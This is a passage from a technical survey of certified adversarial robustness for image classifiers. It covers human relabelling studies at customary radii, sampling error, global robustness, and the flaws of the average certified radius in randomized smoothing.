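Another reply is that the classes are too far apart for the true class to change within the customary radii. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images of different classes in several datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

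| Data set | Smallest distance | Half the distance | Customary radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 2/255, 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23/255 | about 1/255 (their setting) |

The comparison for Restricted ImageNet excludes a few duplicate or very noisy images. Only the MNIST radius of 0.4 exceeds half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. It is still just below 0.41, which is half the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class.

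If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust at r, half that distance. It can do this by giving each input the class of the nearest image. If we move an image by less than r, it is still less than r from an image of its own class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than r from every image of any other class, so its label does not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce accuracy.

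But this proof does not establish the true class of the images in between. The classifier in the proof assigns the whole ball to the class at its centre, which is the assumption in dispute. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that the separation test checks only whether the ball contains a sample from another class.

Suppose a 3 becomes an 8 when we close its two loops with extra strokes. In a real 8, these strokes have brightness 1, so the two digits are 1.0 apart in ℓ∞, and half that distance is 0.5. But people may see an 8 even if the strokes have a brightness of only 0.4 on a black background. That image is 0.4 from the 3 and 0.6 from the real 8.

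The human results show that the true class can change at less than half the distance. On MNIST, people relabelled about a quarter of the hand-altered digits at 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255, slightly below half the distance, reliably fooled people.

The data sets also leave out many images that people can label. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so a shifted or tilted 5 may be much closer to a given 3 than any 5 in the collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples and that the underlying classes may be closer together than the samples are.

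### Photographs at the customary radii

The best evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best adversarially trained network was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

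The human raters judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that the original class was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. If we trust the three raters, who belonged to the team, the class therefore changed for at least 2.8% of the 10,000 test images.

This supports the first step of the argument at 8/255, but not the claim that certified networks make many such errors. The network changed its label on all these images, so it could not have had a valid certificate for the original label. Nobody searched for class changes around the 7,371 images where the network withstood the attack. The share could be much higher there, since altering digits by hand at 0.4 succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm did.

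More recent evidence at this radius is anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two images perturbed within 8/255. Most people saw a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea, but they chose from a short list of classes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) produced CIFAR-10 images that a network still labelled correctly, while a separate recogniser labelled only about 49% of them correctly. A pilot with five people supported this gap, but the perturbations were large and clearly visible.

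Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design ℓ2 perturbations of ImageNet images meant to change what people see. At a radius of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular new class, people chose it more than 10% of the time only at radii of about 9 or more, which is three times the largest customary radius.

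More robust ImageNet networks also show little sign of agreeing less with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 networks from a robustness leaderboard on images designed to make other robust networks disagree. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network's agreement with people did not vary significantly with its accuracy under attack at 4/255. The images were not confined to ε-balls around photographs, so the results do not measure how often the true class changes inside one.

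### Which customary radii are affected

| Setting | Evidence of class changes | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | people relabelled up to 88% of digits | strong for almost any useful score |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | people relabelled up to 26% of digits | strong for scores above about 74% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | none in these studies | weak |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 2.8% of images | limited, but not fully tested |
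| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | none in these studies | weak |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | none; one brightness step per value | negligible |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 to 108/255 | not tested with people | probably weak |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 to 3 | targeted changes rare below about 9 | weak |

At the MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4, a higher certified accuracy can therefore mean a worse classifier, so high scores there are of little use for ranking classifiers. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at the ImageNet radii, a classifier could probably score much higher without having to mislabel images whose true class has changed.

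## What the number says about inputs outside the test set

A certified accuracy of 64% can be read as three different claims:

- For 64% of the test images, the label is correct and no perturbation within the radius changes it.
- About 64% of new images from the same source would also have correct and provably stable labels.
- The classifier resists perturbations of this size on any input.

The proofs establish the claim about the test images. The claim about new images is a statistical estimate, justified if the test images are a random sample. The claim about every input is false for any useful classifier, however high its certified accuracy.

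Each proof covers infinitely many untested images, all within ε of a test image. A different photograph, even one of a cat that appears in the test set, will almost always be more than ε from every test image.

### From test images to new images

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a network correctly classifies an image drawn at random from the whole source of images and is locally robust at that image. Nobody can compute this probability, because the source is known only through a finite sample. Certified accuracy on the test set estimates the share of the source that a verifier could certify.

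*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the true class never changes within ε of an image from the source, accuracy on attacked images from the source is at least the certified share. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because a correctly classified and certified image keeps its correct label whatever the attacker does within the radius. As the previous section showed, the condition is reasonable for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but fails for MNIST at 0.3.

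The remaining uncertainty comes from the sample. If a share p of n random test images counts as certified, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 test images, so the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points and the true figure probably lies between 44.6% and 53.4%. The CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 64.41% on 10,000 test images, so its margin is 0.9 points.

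This formula is approximate and works well for large samples. Mangal and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and any true share. At 95% confidence it gives a margin of √(ln 40/(2n)), which is 6.1 points for 500 images and 1.4 points for 10,000.

Smoothing has a second source of error, the random noise in the copies of each image. The earlier lower bound of 48.0% for the ImageNet classifier accounts only for this error, on the same 500 images. The choice of images adds far more uncertainty.

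### Which images researchers test

Certification time largely determines the size of the sample. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. According to Mangal and colleagues, tests of smoothing on ImageNet typically use such a 1% subset. These are the margins for several results from earlier sections:

| Evaluation | Test images | Certified accuracy | 95% margin |
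|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS, Lipschitz certificates | all 500,000 | 62.69% | ±0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP, ℓ∞ 2/255 | all 10,000 | 64.41% | ±0.9 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, ℓ2 0.5 | 500 | 49% | ±4.4 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, ℓ2 3.0 | 500 | 12% | ±2.8 |
| MNIST, adversarial training, one hour per image | first 100 | 19% | ±7.7 |

*SDP-CROWN* compared verifiers on the first 200 test images, which gives a margin of error of 6.9 points for a certified accuracy of 50%. These images were not chosen at random, but they can be treated as a random sample if their order is unrelated to how hard they are. A sample of 500 ImageNet images cannot include all 1,000 classes, so it gives little information about any single class.

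The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would reduce the margin from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4.

### Comparing two methods on the same images

Suppose method A certifies 49% of 500 images and method B certifies 46%. If each method had its own random sample, the 95% margin for the difference would be 6.2 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. But researchers usually test both methods on the same images. If the sample contains many easy images, both scores rise, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference.

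A paired test uses this by ignoring the images on which the methods agree. The best-known version, McNemar's test, asks whether the images that only one method certifies are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. The same lead of 3 points can be strong or weak evidence:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Certified only by A | 25 | 85 |
| Certified only by B | 10 | 70 |
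| Lead of A | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% margin for the lead | ±2.3 points | ±4.9 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the methods are equally good | 1.7% | 26% |

The two percentages alone are not enough to work out this table. Researchers also have to publish which images each method certified, or at least how many images only one method certified.

Certified networks tend to agree on which inputs they certify. Mao and colleagues trained six networks on MNIST with different methods and counted how many of them certified each of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.1. Of these images, 9,743 were certified by all six networks and 93 by none. If the networks' failures had been independent, only about 9,062 images would have been certified by all six, and practically every image would have been certified by at least one.

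The ranking of the six networks therefore depends on 164 images. The best network certified 98.52% of the test set and the worst 98.21%, a difference of 31 images, or 0.31 points. An unpaired test gives a margin of error of 0.35 points, which is larger than the difference. A paired test gives a margin of at most 0.25 points, which is smaller, because the two networks can disagree on at most 164 images. Even the paired test overstates the evidence, since the best and worst of six networks will usually differ somewhat by chance.

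Even a convincing paired test compares only two networks. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports that a different random seed or a small change in the training settings can raise certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. Showing that one training method is better than another therefore requires several training runs of each.

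### Why the test images must be new

The statistical argument also requires that the classifier does not depend on the test images. To see why, suppose someone knows all the test images and their labels in advance, and builds this classifier for CIFAR-10:

1. If the input is within ε of a test image, return the label of that test image.
2. Otherwise, return "frog".

The rule works as long as test images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so that the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. At ε = 2/255, they must be more than 0.016 apart, and the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212. The classifier then has a certified accuracy of 100%, and every proof is valid, but it classifies only about 10% of new photographs correctly.

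The 10,000 balls together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of the space of possible images, and the classifier could do anything outside them. Random sampling makes certified accuracy informative about new images, but the sampling argument fails here because the classifier was built around the sample. Testing the classifier on 100 new images would reveal the problem.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a two-class classifier has local Lipschitz certificates at a finite set of points, another classifier gives those points the same labels and can certify all of them with a single global Lipschitz constant. The second classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the boundary between the classes. A small Lipschitz constant and perfect certified accuracy on known images therefore do not guarantee good predictions on new ones. Researchers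 who tune their settings on the test set also make their results depend on known images, though to a lesser degree.

Training images are unsuitable for the same reason, since the network has been fitted to them. How much this matters depends on the training method. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports an extreme case in which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 ended with accuracy under attack nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

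Certified training seems to overfit less. Altstidl and colleagues studied SortNet, a network designed for ℓ∞ certificates, on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, clean accuracy was 4.16 points higher on training images than on test images. Without dropout, the gap was 12.89 points, and certified accuracy on the test set fell from 39.72% to 37.44%.

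Adding millions of images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set nearly closed the gap and raised the certified accuracy of the network without dropout to 41.71%. Across four kinds of network, those with the largest gap gained the most. SortNet mainly gained larger certified radii on unseen images, while LOT, another network, mainly classified more of them correctly.

These gaps are in clean accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how much certified accuracy would differ between training and test images. Other evidence is mixed. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly, and increased a penalty on the weights until training and validation results roughly matched. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes the opposite problem in Lipschitz-based training, where the network fits even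 the training images poorly and uses much of its capacity on the hardest ones.

### Images from a different source

A random sample of CIFAR-10 images supports conclusions about images collected in the same way, but a camera in use may produce darker or foggier images. Suppose a fifth of its images are foggy, and certified accuracy is 30% on these and 64% on the rest. Overall certified accuracy is then 57%, far outside the margin of 0.9 points around 64%.

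*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured such a drop for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. It compared three ways of training the base classifier, using the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero.

The radius fell least under fine-grained corruptions such as pixel noise. It fell most under fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, by more than half in the worst cases. Networks from research on empirical robustness stayed accurate on the same images, so the images were still recognisable. The researchers also added artificial wave patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 4. Broad, smooth patterns reduced the average radius to below 0.3 for all three training methods, while fine patterns reduced it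 much less.

The certificates for the original images remain valid but do not cover changes such as fog or a change in brightness. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, several times the radii in these experiments. A certificate computed for a foggy image is also valid, but fewer foggy images get a useful one.

Training on images with a wider range of artificial distortions can increase the certified radius on corrupted images. When Sun and colleagues did this, the average certified radius on corrupted images was 18.3% higher than with other methods on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% higher on CIFAR-100.

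Mao and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of networks trained for deterministic certificates on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST digits, and divided it by accuracy on the original digits. Certified training often did considerably better than standard training, but it did much worse on some corruptions. It failed most clearly on brightness changes, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training did better than adversarial training when only the edges of the digits remained, and worse when the images had an added stripe.

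The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the most accurate on corrupted digits, and the results on CIFAR-10-C were similar. Certified accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of which network will be most accurate on corrupted ones. These tests measured ordinary accuracy, not how many corrupted images a verifier could certify.

### Local and global robustness

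To make a claim about every input, we need a different definition. A classifier F is globally robust at radius ε if

for all x and x′ :  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  F(x) = F(x′)

Global robustness differs from local robustness only in that x is no longer a given image, but this makes it a different kind of property. For a given x, we can run the network once and note its label, say "cat". Local robustness then means that F(x′) is "cat" for every x′ in the ball, so a single run on an x′ with a different label refutes it. Computer scientists call a property that one run can refute a safety property. In global robustness, neither label is known in advance. It is called a 2-safety property because refuting it takes two runs, on a pair of nearby inputs with different labels.

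A verifier can handle both runs at once by treating two copies of the network as one larger network, a technique called self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses it. Self-composition doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations of active and inactive units. For a network with 15 ReLUs, that number rises from 32,768 to about a billion. The verifier also has to search the whole input space instead of one small ball.

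*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes global robustness as infeasible for the verifiers of 2017. It has since become feasible for small networks. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, put the previous limit at 15 ReLUs and extended it to 500. Their method analyzes both copies of the network together and bounds the difference between them directly, which gives a tighter result than subtracting two independent bounds. By comparison, a complete verifier had already handled local robustness for small MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs in 2017.

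### Only a constant classifier is globally robust

Computing power is not the main obstacle, because no useful image classifier satisfies the definition. Take any two images a and b whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, such as a cat and a truck:

1. Draw a straight line from a to b. Every point on it is also a valid image, because each pixel value stays between its values in a and b.
2. Divide the line into N equal steps, with N large enough that each step has length at most ε. Call the points x₀ = a, x₁, x₂, and so on up to x_N = b.
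3. Global robustness requires F(x₀) = F(x₁), because these two images are at most ε apart. It also requires F(x₁) = F(x₂), and so on along the line.
4. Therefore F(a) = F(b), so the cat and the truck have the same label.

Since a and b could be any images, F gives every image the same label. For an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 128 steps are enough to connect any two images. A smaller radius only makes the chain longer. The argument works for any connected input space, because a chain of small steps connects any two points in it.

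It fails when the inputs fall into separate groups. If an input includes a category such as a person's occupation, and changing the category counts as a large step, no chain of small steps leads from one occupation to another. The classifier may then give each group its own label.

Every image classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them and is not locally robust at images close to that boundary. A certified accuracy of 100% would mean only that none of the test images were that close to the boundary.

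### Weaker forms of global robustness

One way to repair the definition is to let the classifier abstain. Leino and colleagues require only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different labels, and an abstention is compatible with any label. The chain from the cat to the truck can now begin with "cat", pass through a stretch of abstentions and end with "truck". The classifier must abstain in a zone at least ε wide between any two classes.

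Their GloRo networks do this with Lipschitz constants. Let K_i bound how fast the score of class i can change. If class j has the highest score, the network computes the highest value that any rival could effectively reach within the radius:

rival score = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j) × ε over all other classes i

Here y_i is the score of class i, and the term with K_j accounts for a possible drop in the winning score. If the result is higher than the winning score, the network abstains. Suppose "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 1.8, and both constants are 1. At ε = 0.5 the result is 2.8, so the network returns "cat". At ε = 0.7 it is 3.2, so the network abstains.

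A network that abstains whenever it cannot certify its label at radius ε/2 is globally robust at radius ε. If it labels two inputs at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The underlying classifier must then give the midpoint the same label as each input, so the two inputs have the same label.

This guarantee holds for every input, but a classifier that always abstains satisfies it too. To know whether the network is useful, we have to measure how often it returns the correct label on a test set. For a GloRo network, this share is the certified accuracy of the underlying classifier. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reached 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

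In 2024, Athavale and colleagues proposed another repair, based on the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the confidence at an input is above a threshold, the network must give every input within ε the same label. The label may change near the boundary, where confidence is low. For a small network that rates credit applicants as good or bad risks, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property at thresholds above 0.75.

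The 2026 paper uses a weaker condition, which requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident at both. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the paper reports proofs at all confidence thresholds above 0.5. With two classes the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes almost no inputs. By the chain argument, the network's label probably depends very little on the continuous inputs.

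A third option is to consider only likely inputs. Most points in the space of possible images look like random noise, and nobody needs a stable label for those. But *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the set of relevant balls has no formal definition, and that researchers often estimate it with the balls around test images. The result is again certified accuracy on a random sample.

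### A certificate for any input

The constant in a Lipschitz certificate holds over the whole input space, so it gives a certified radius for any image, including unseen ones. But the radius is proportional to the margin at that image, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a fixed radius for every input. In the earlier example with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin of 0.01 would give a radius of only 0.007.

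The margin and the certified radius both fall to zero somewhere on any line from an image the network labels "cat" to one it labels "truck". Brau and colleagues add that if training does not encourage large margins, the certified radii can be correct but close to zero almost everywhere.

A classifier can mislabel a new image and still have a large certified radius for it. *Position* gives the extreme example of a smoothed classifier that returns the same class and the same certified radius for every image.

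### When the received image has already been perturbed

In a test, the researcher certifies a clean image and knows its correct label. A deployed system receives an image x that an attacker may already have changed, and it can certify only the ball around x.

A certificate for an image x that the system receives is still useful if an attacker can move an image by at most ε. Mangal and colleagues point out that the original image then lies within ε of x. If the system certifies x at radius ε, the classifier gives the original the same label, so the attack has not changed the label. The label may still be wrong, but then the classifier would also have mislabelled the original.

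The guarantee depends on how far the attacker can move the input. Suppose a cat image is 0.3 from the boundary with "dog", and the attacker moves it 0.8 straight across. It is now 0.5 beyond the boundary, and a good verifier may certify "dog" with a radius of almost 0.5. *Position* therefore argues that a certificate does not reveal whether someone has attacked the image. It adds that an attacker who can see the certificates learns how far to move.

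An attacker can also try to make the system refuse to answer. This can happen if the system rejects any image it receives whose certified radius is below ε. When a clean image has a certified radius of exactly ε, no perturbation of size up to ε changes its label, but a perturbed copy may be very close to the decision boundary, and the system would reject it. The clean image needs a radius of at least 2ε to guarantee an answer, because a perturbation of size ε can reduce the radius by at most ε.

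If a system rejects inputs that are not certified at radius ε, the share of correct answers it can guarantee against attacks of size up to ε is its certified accuracy at 2ε. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.50 had a certified accuracy of 46% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Against attacks of size up to 0.5, such a system could guarantee correct answers for about 37% of images, even with exact vote probabilities.

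## One radius, several radii or an average radius

A classifier has a different certified accuracy at every radius. Let Rᵢ be the certified radius of test image i, counted as zero if the classifier mislabels the image. Then for any positive r,

c(r) = the share of test images with Rᵢ ≥ r

Certified accuracy plotted against the radius r is a curve that starts at clean accuracy and never rises. The drop between two radii is the share of images whose certified radius lies between them. Certified accuracy at a single radius is one point on this curve.

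### Curves that cross

Hu and colleagues list ten networks with ℓ2 Lipschitz certificates on CIFAR-10. Four of them show how curves can cross:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-20 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

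At 36/255, LOT-20's certified accuracy is 0.3 points higher than AOL Large's, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 10,000 test images. It is 6.9 points lower at 72/255 and 12.7 points lower at 108/255. A paper that reported only the smallest radius would make the two networks look equally good, because that radius is close to the point where their curves cross. LOT-20 labels more images correctly, but many of its certified radii are small. Between 36/255 and 72/255, its certified accuracy falls by 14.8 points, while AOL Large's falls by 7.6.

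Among the ten networks, AOL Large ranks eighth at 36/255, fourth at 72/255 and first at 108/255. The order can also change between two sizes of the same design. The larger LipNeXt network is 2.0 points ahead of the smaller one at 36/255 and 2.6 points behind it at 108/255.

Researchers who study attacks noticed the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing results at a single radius with whole curves, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the choice of radius can heavily bias a ranking. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes evaluation at a single fixed radius as standard.

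Computation is one obstacle to reporting the whole curve of accuracy against radius. A curve based on attacks requires a search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing produce a radius for every image, so they give the whole curve with no extra computation, but a branch-and-bound verifier has to run again at each new radius.

### The best noise level at each radius

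With randomized smoothing, researchers often train several classifiers at different noise levels and report the best result at each radius. Cohen and colleagues do this in their main ImageNet table, where certified accuracy is 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

These four figures come from three classifiers, none of which achieves them all. The σ = 0.25 classifier achieves the 49% but certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0 or above. The σ = 1.00 classifier achieves the 12%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 11 percentage points below the best result. The figures show what the training method can achieve if the user knows the relevant radius in advance.

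A system cannot obtain all four by running the three classifiers and using whichever gives the largest radius. Each certificate guarantees the label of only one smoothed classifier, so if the system chooses a classifier for each image, a small perturbation might change the choice, and the newly chosen classifier might return a different label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may vary between inputs as long as it stays constant within each certified region. The paper uses this result to build a method that does well at both small and large radii, which it describes as impossible with a fixed noise level.

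### The average certified radius is the area under the curve

The average certified radius summarises the whole curve in one number. It is the mean of Rᵢ over the test set, and it equals the area under the curve. To see why, write each radius as an integral that adds up 1 for every r below Rᵢ and 0 for every r above it:

Rᵢ = ∫₀^∞ [1 if Rᵢ ≥ r, otherwise 0] dr

Averaging over the images turns the left side into the average certified radius and the expression inside the integral into c(r):

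average certified radius = ∫₀^∞ c(r) dr

Suppose four images have certified radii of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.4. The certified accuracy curve is at 75% up to a radius of 0.2, at 50% up to 0.5 and at 25% up to 0.9. The area under the curve is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4, which is also 0.4.

Average certified radius became the usual way to claim progress in randomized smoothing. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of the papers claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average without improving at every radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the average to estimate how much certification weakens with fewer noisy copies.

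### A constant classifier with an unlimited average

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. The proof is short:

1. With K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the test images. The classifier always returns this class.
2. All N noisy copies of an image get the same label, so each correctly labelled image has the largest certified radius that N samples allow, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
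3. The average is therefore at least (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit.

The growth in the last step is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.00 and the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier has an average radius of 0.38. Reaching 0.844, the best average that Sun and colleagues report at this noise level, would take more than 10¹⁷ samples per image. Raising σ is much easier because noise does not affect a constant classifier, and at σ = 2.5 its average is 0.95 with the usual number of samples. Comparing averages across noise levels is therefore especially unreliable.

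The number of samples can also change a ranking. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier is right on half of the images. The other classifier is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9, meaning that it labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. The last row extends their example to the usual sample size:

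| Samples N | Average, constant classifier | Average, p_A = 0.9 everywhere | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p_A = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | constant |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | constant |

Both classifiers are the same in every row. Above 200 samples, the constant classifier has the larger average radius, because its radius on half of the images keeps growing while the other classifier's radius approaches 1.28.

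Certified accuracy at one radius avoids this mistake only if the radius is small enough. With 100,000 samples, the useful classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at a radius of 1.5, while the other classifier has 50% at both.

### Why easy images dominate the average

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises ever more steeply as p_A approaches 1. For a known p_A, its slope is

dR/dp_A = σ × √(2π) × exp(R²/(2σ²))

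In randomized smoothing, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) increases with p_A at a rate of about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 2,500σ at 0.9999. A small increase in p_A can therefore add far more to the average radius on an image that the network already labels correctly under almost any noise than the same increase on a hard image.

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 means correcting the labels of 900 copies, and it increases the certified radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. For an image that the network always mislabels, the same gain in the average radius would require raising p_A from 0 to 0.76, or correcting 76,000 copies. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.49 would not increase the average.

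Sun and colleagues found signs that training methods had adapted to this. They compared newer methods with Gaussian training, the simple approach of Cohen and colleagues, which trains the base classifier on noisy images. With the newer methods, more images had p_A near 1, but more also had p_A near 0. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones influenced the network's weights during training. Easy images had 0.45 times as much influence as hard ones under Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as much under CAT-RS, which had the best earlier averages on CIFAR-10.

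Classifiers with similar average radii can also have quite different accuracies at individual radii. At σ = 1.00, two methods called MACER and Consistency had average radii of 0.760 and 0.757. MACER's clean accuracy was 6.2 points lower, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 was 2.2 points higher.

### Training on the easy images

To test how far a focus on easy images could go, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

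- Partway through training, they discarded the training images whose p_A was still below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.50 and 58% at σ = 1.00.
- They showed the network images with larger estimated certified radii more often.
- They adjusted the random noise on each easy image, without changing its ℓ2 norm, to look for a version that the network mislabelled.

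The result was the highest average on CIFAR-10 at each noise level. These are the certified accuracies at several radii, with the new method listed as "easy images":

| σ | Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
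| 0.25 | Easy images | 0.564 | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
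| 1.00 | Easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% |

At σ = 0.50, the new method's accuracy is 9.4 percentage points lower than that of Gaussian training, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 19.6 points higher. This is a large improvement in the average radius, although a user who cares about small perturbations would be worse off.

The new method's record is secure only at σ = 1.00. At σ = 0.25, it averaged 0.561 over three training runs, below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training, but did not set a record.

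Discarding hard images was also not the main cause of the lower clean accuracy at σ = 0.25. At that noise level, discarding alone raised the average radius from 0.486 to 0.515 and left clean accuracy at about 81%, while adjusting the noise alone raised the average radius to 0.537 and cut clean accuracy to 76.7%. But at σ = 1.00, where far more images were discarded, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

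The experiment therefore shows that a method can reach a top average while ignoring many hard images, but not that the earlier progress was worthless. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the field has made progress, because certified accuracy at large radii has risen.

### Reporting the best result at each radius

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. Applied to their own results, this gives:

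| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Easy images | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

The method built to exploit the average radius has the highest certified accuracy of all the methods tested at every radius above zero, though it never leads CAT-RS by more than 2 points. Only its clean accuracy is lower than that of Gaussian training.

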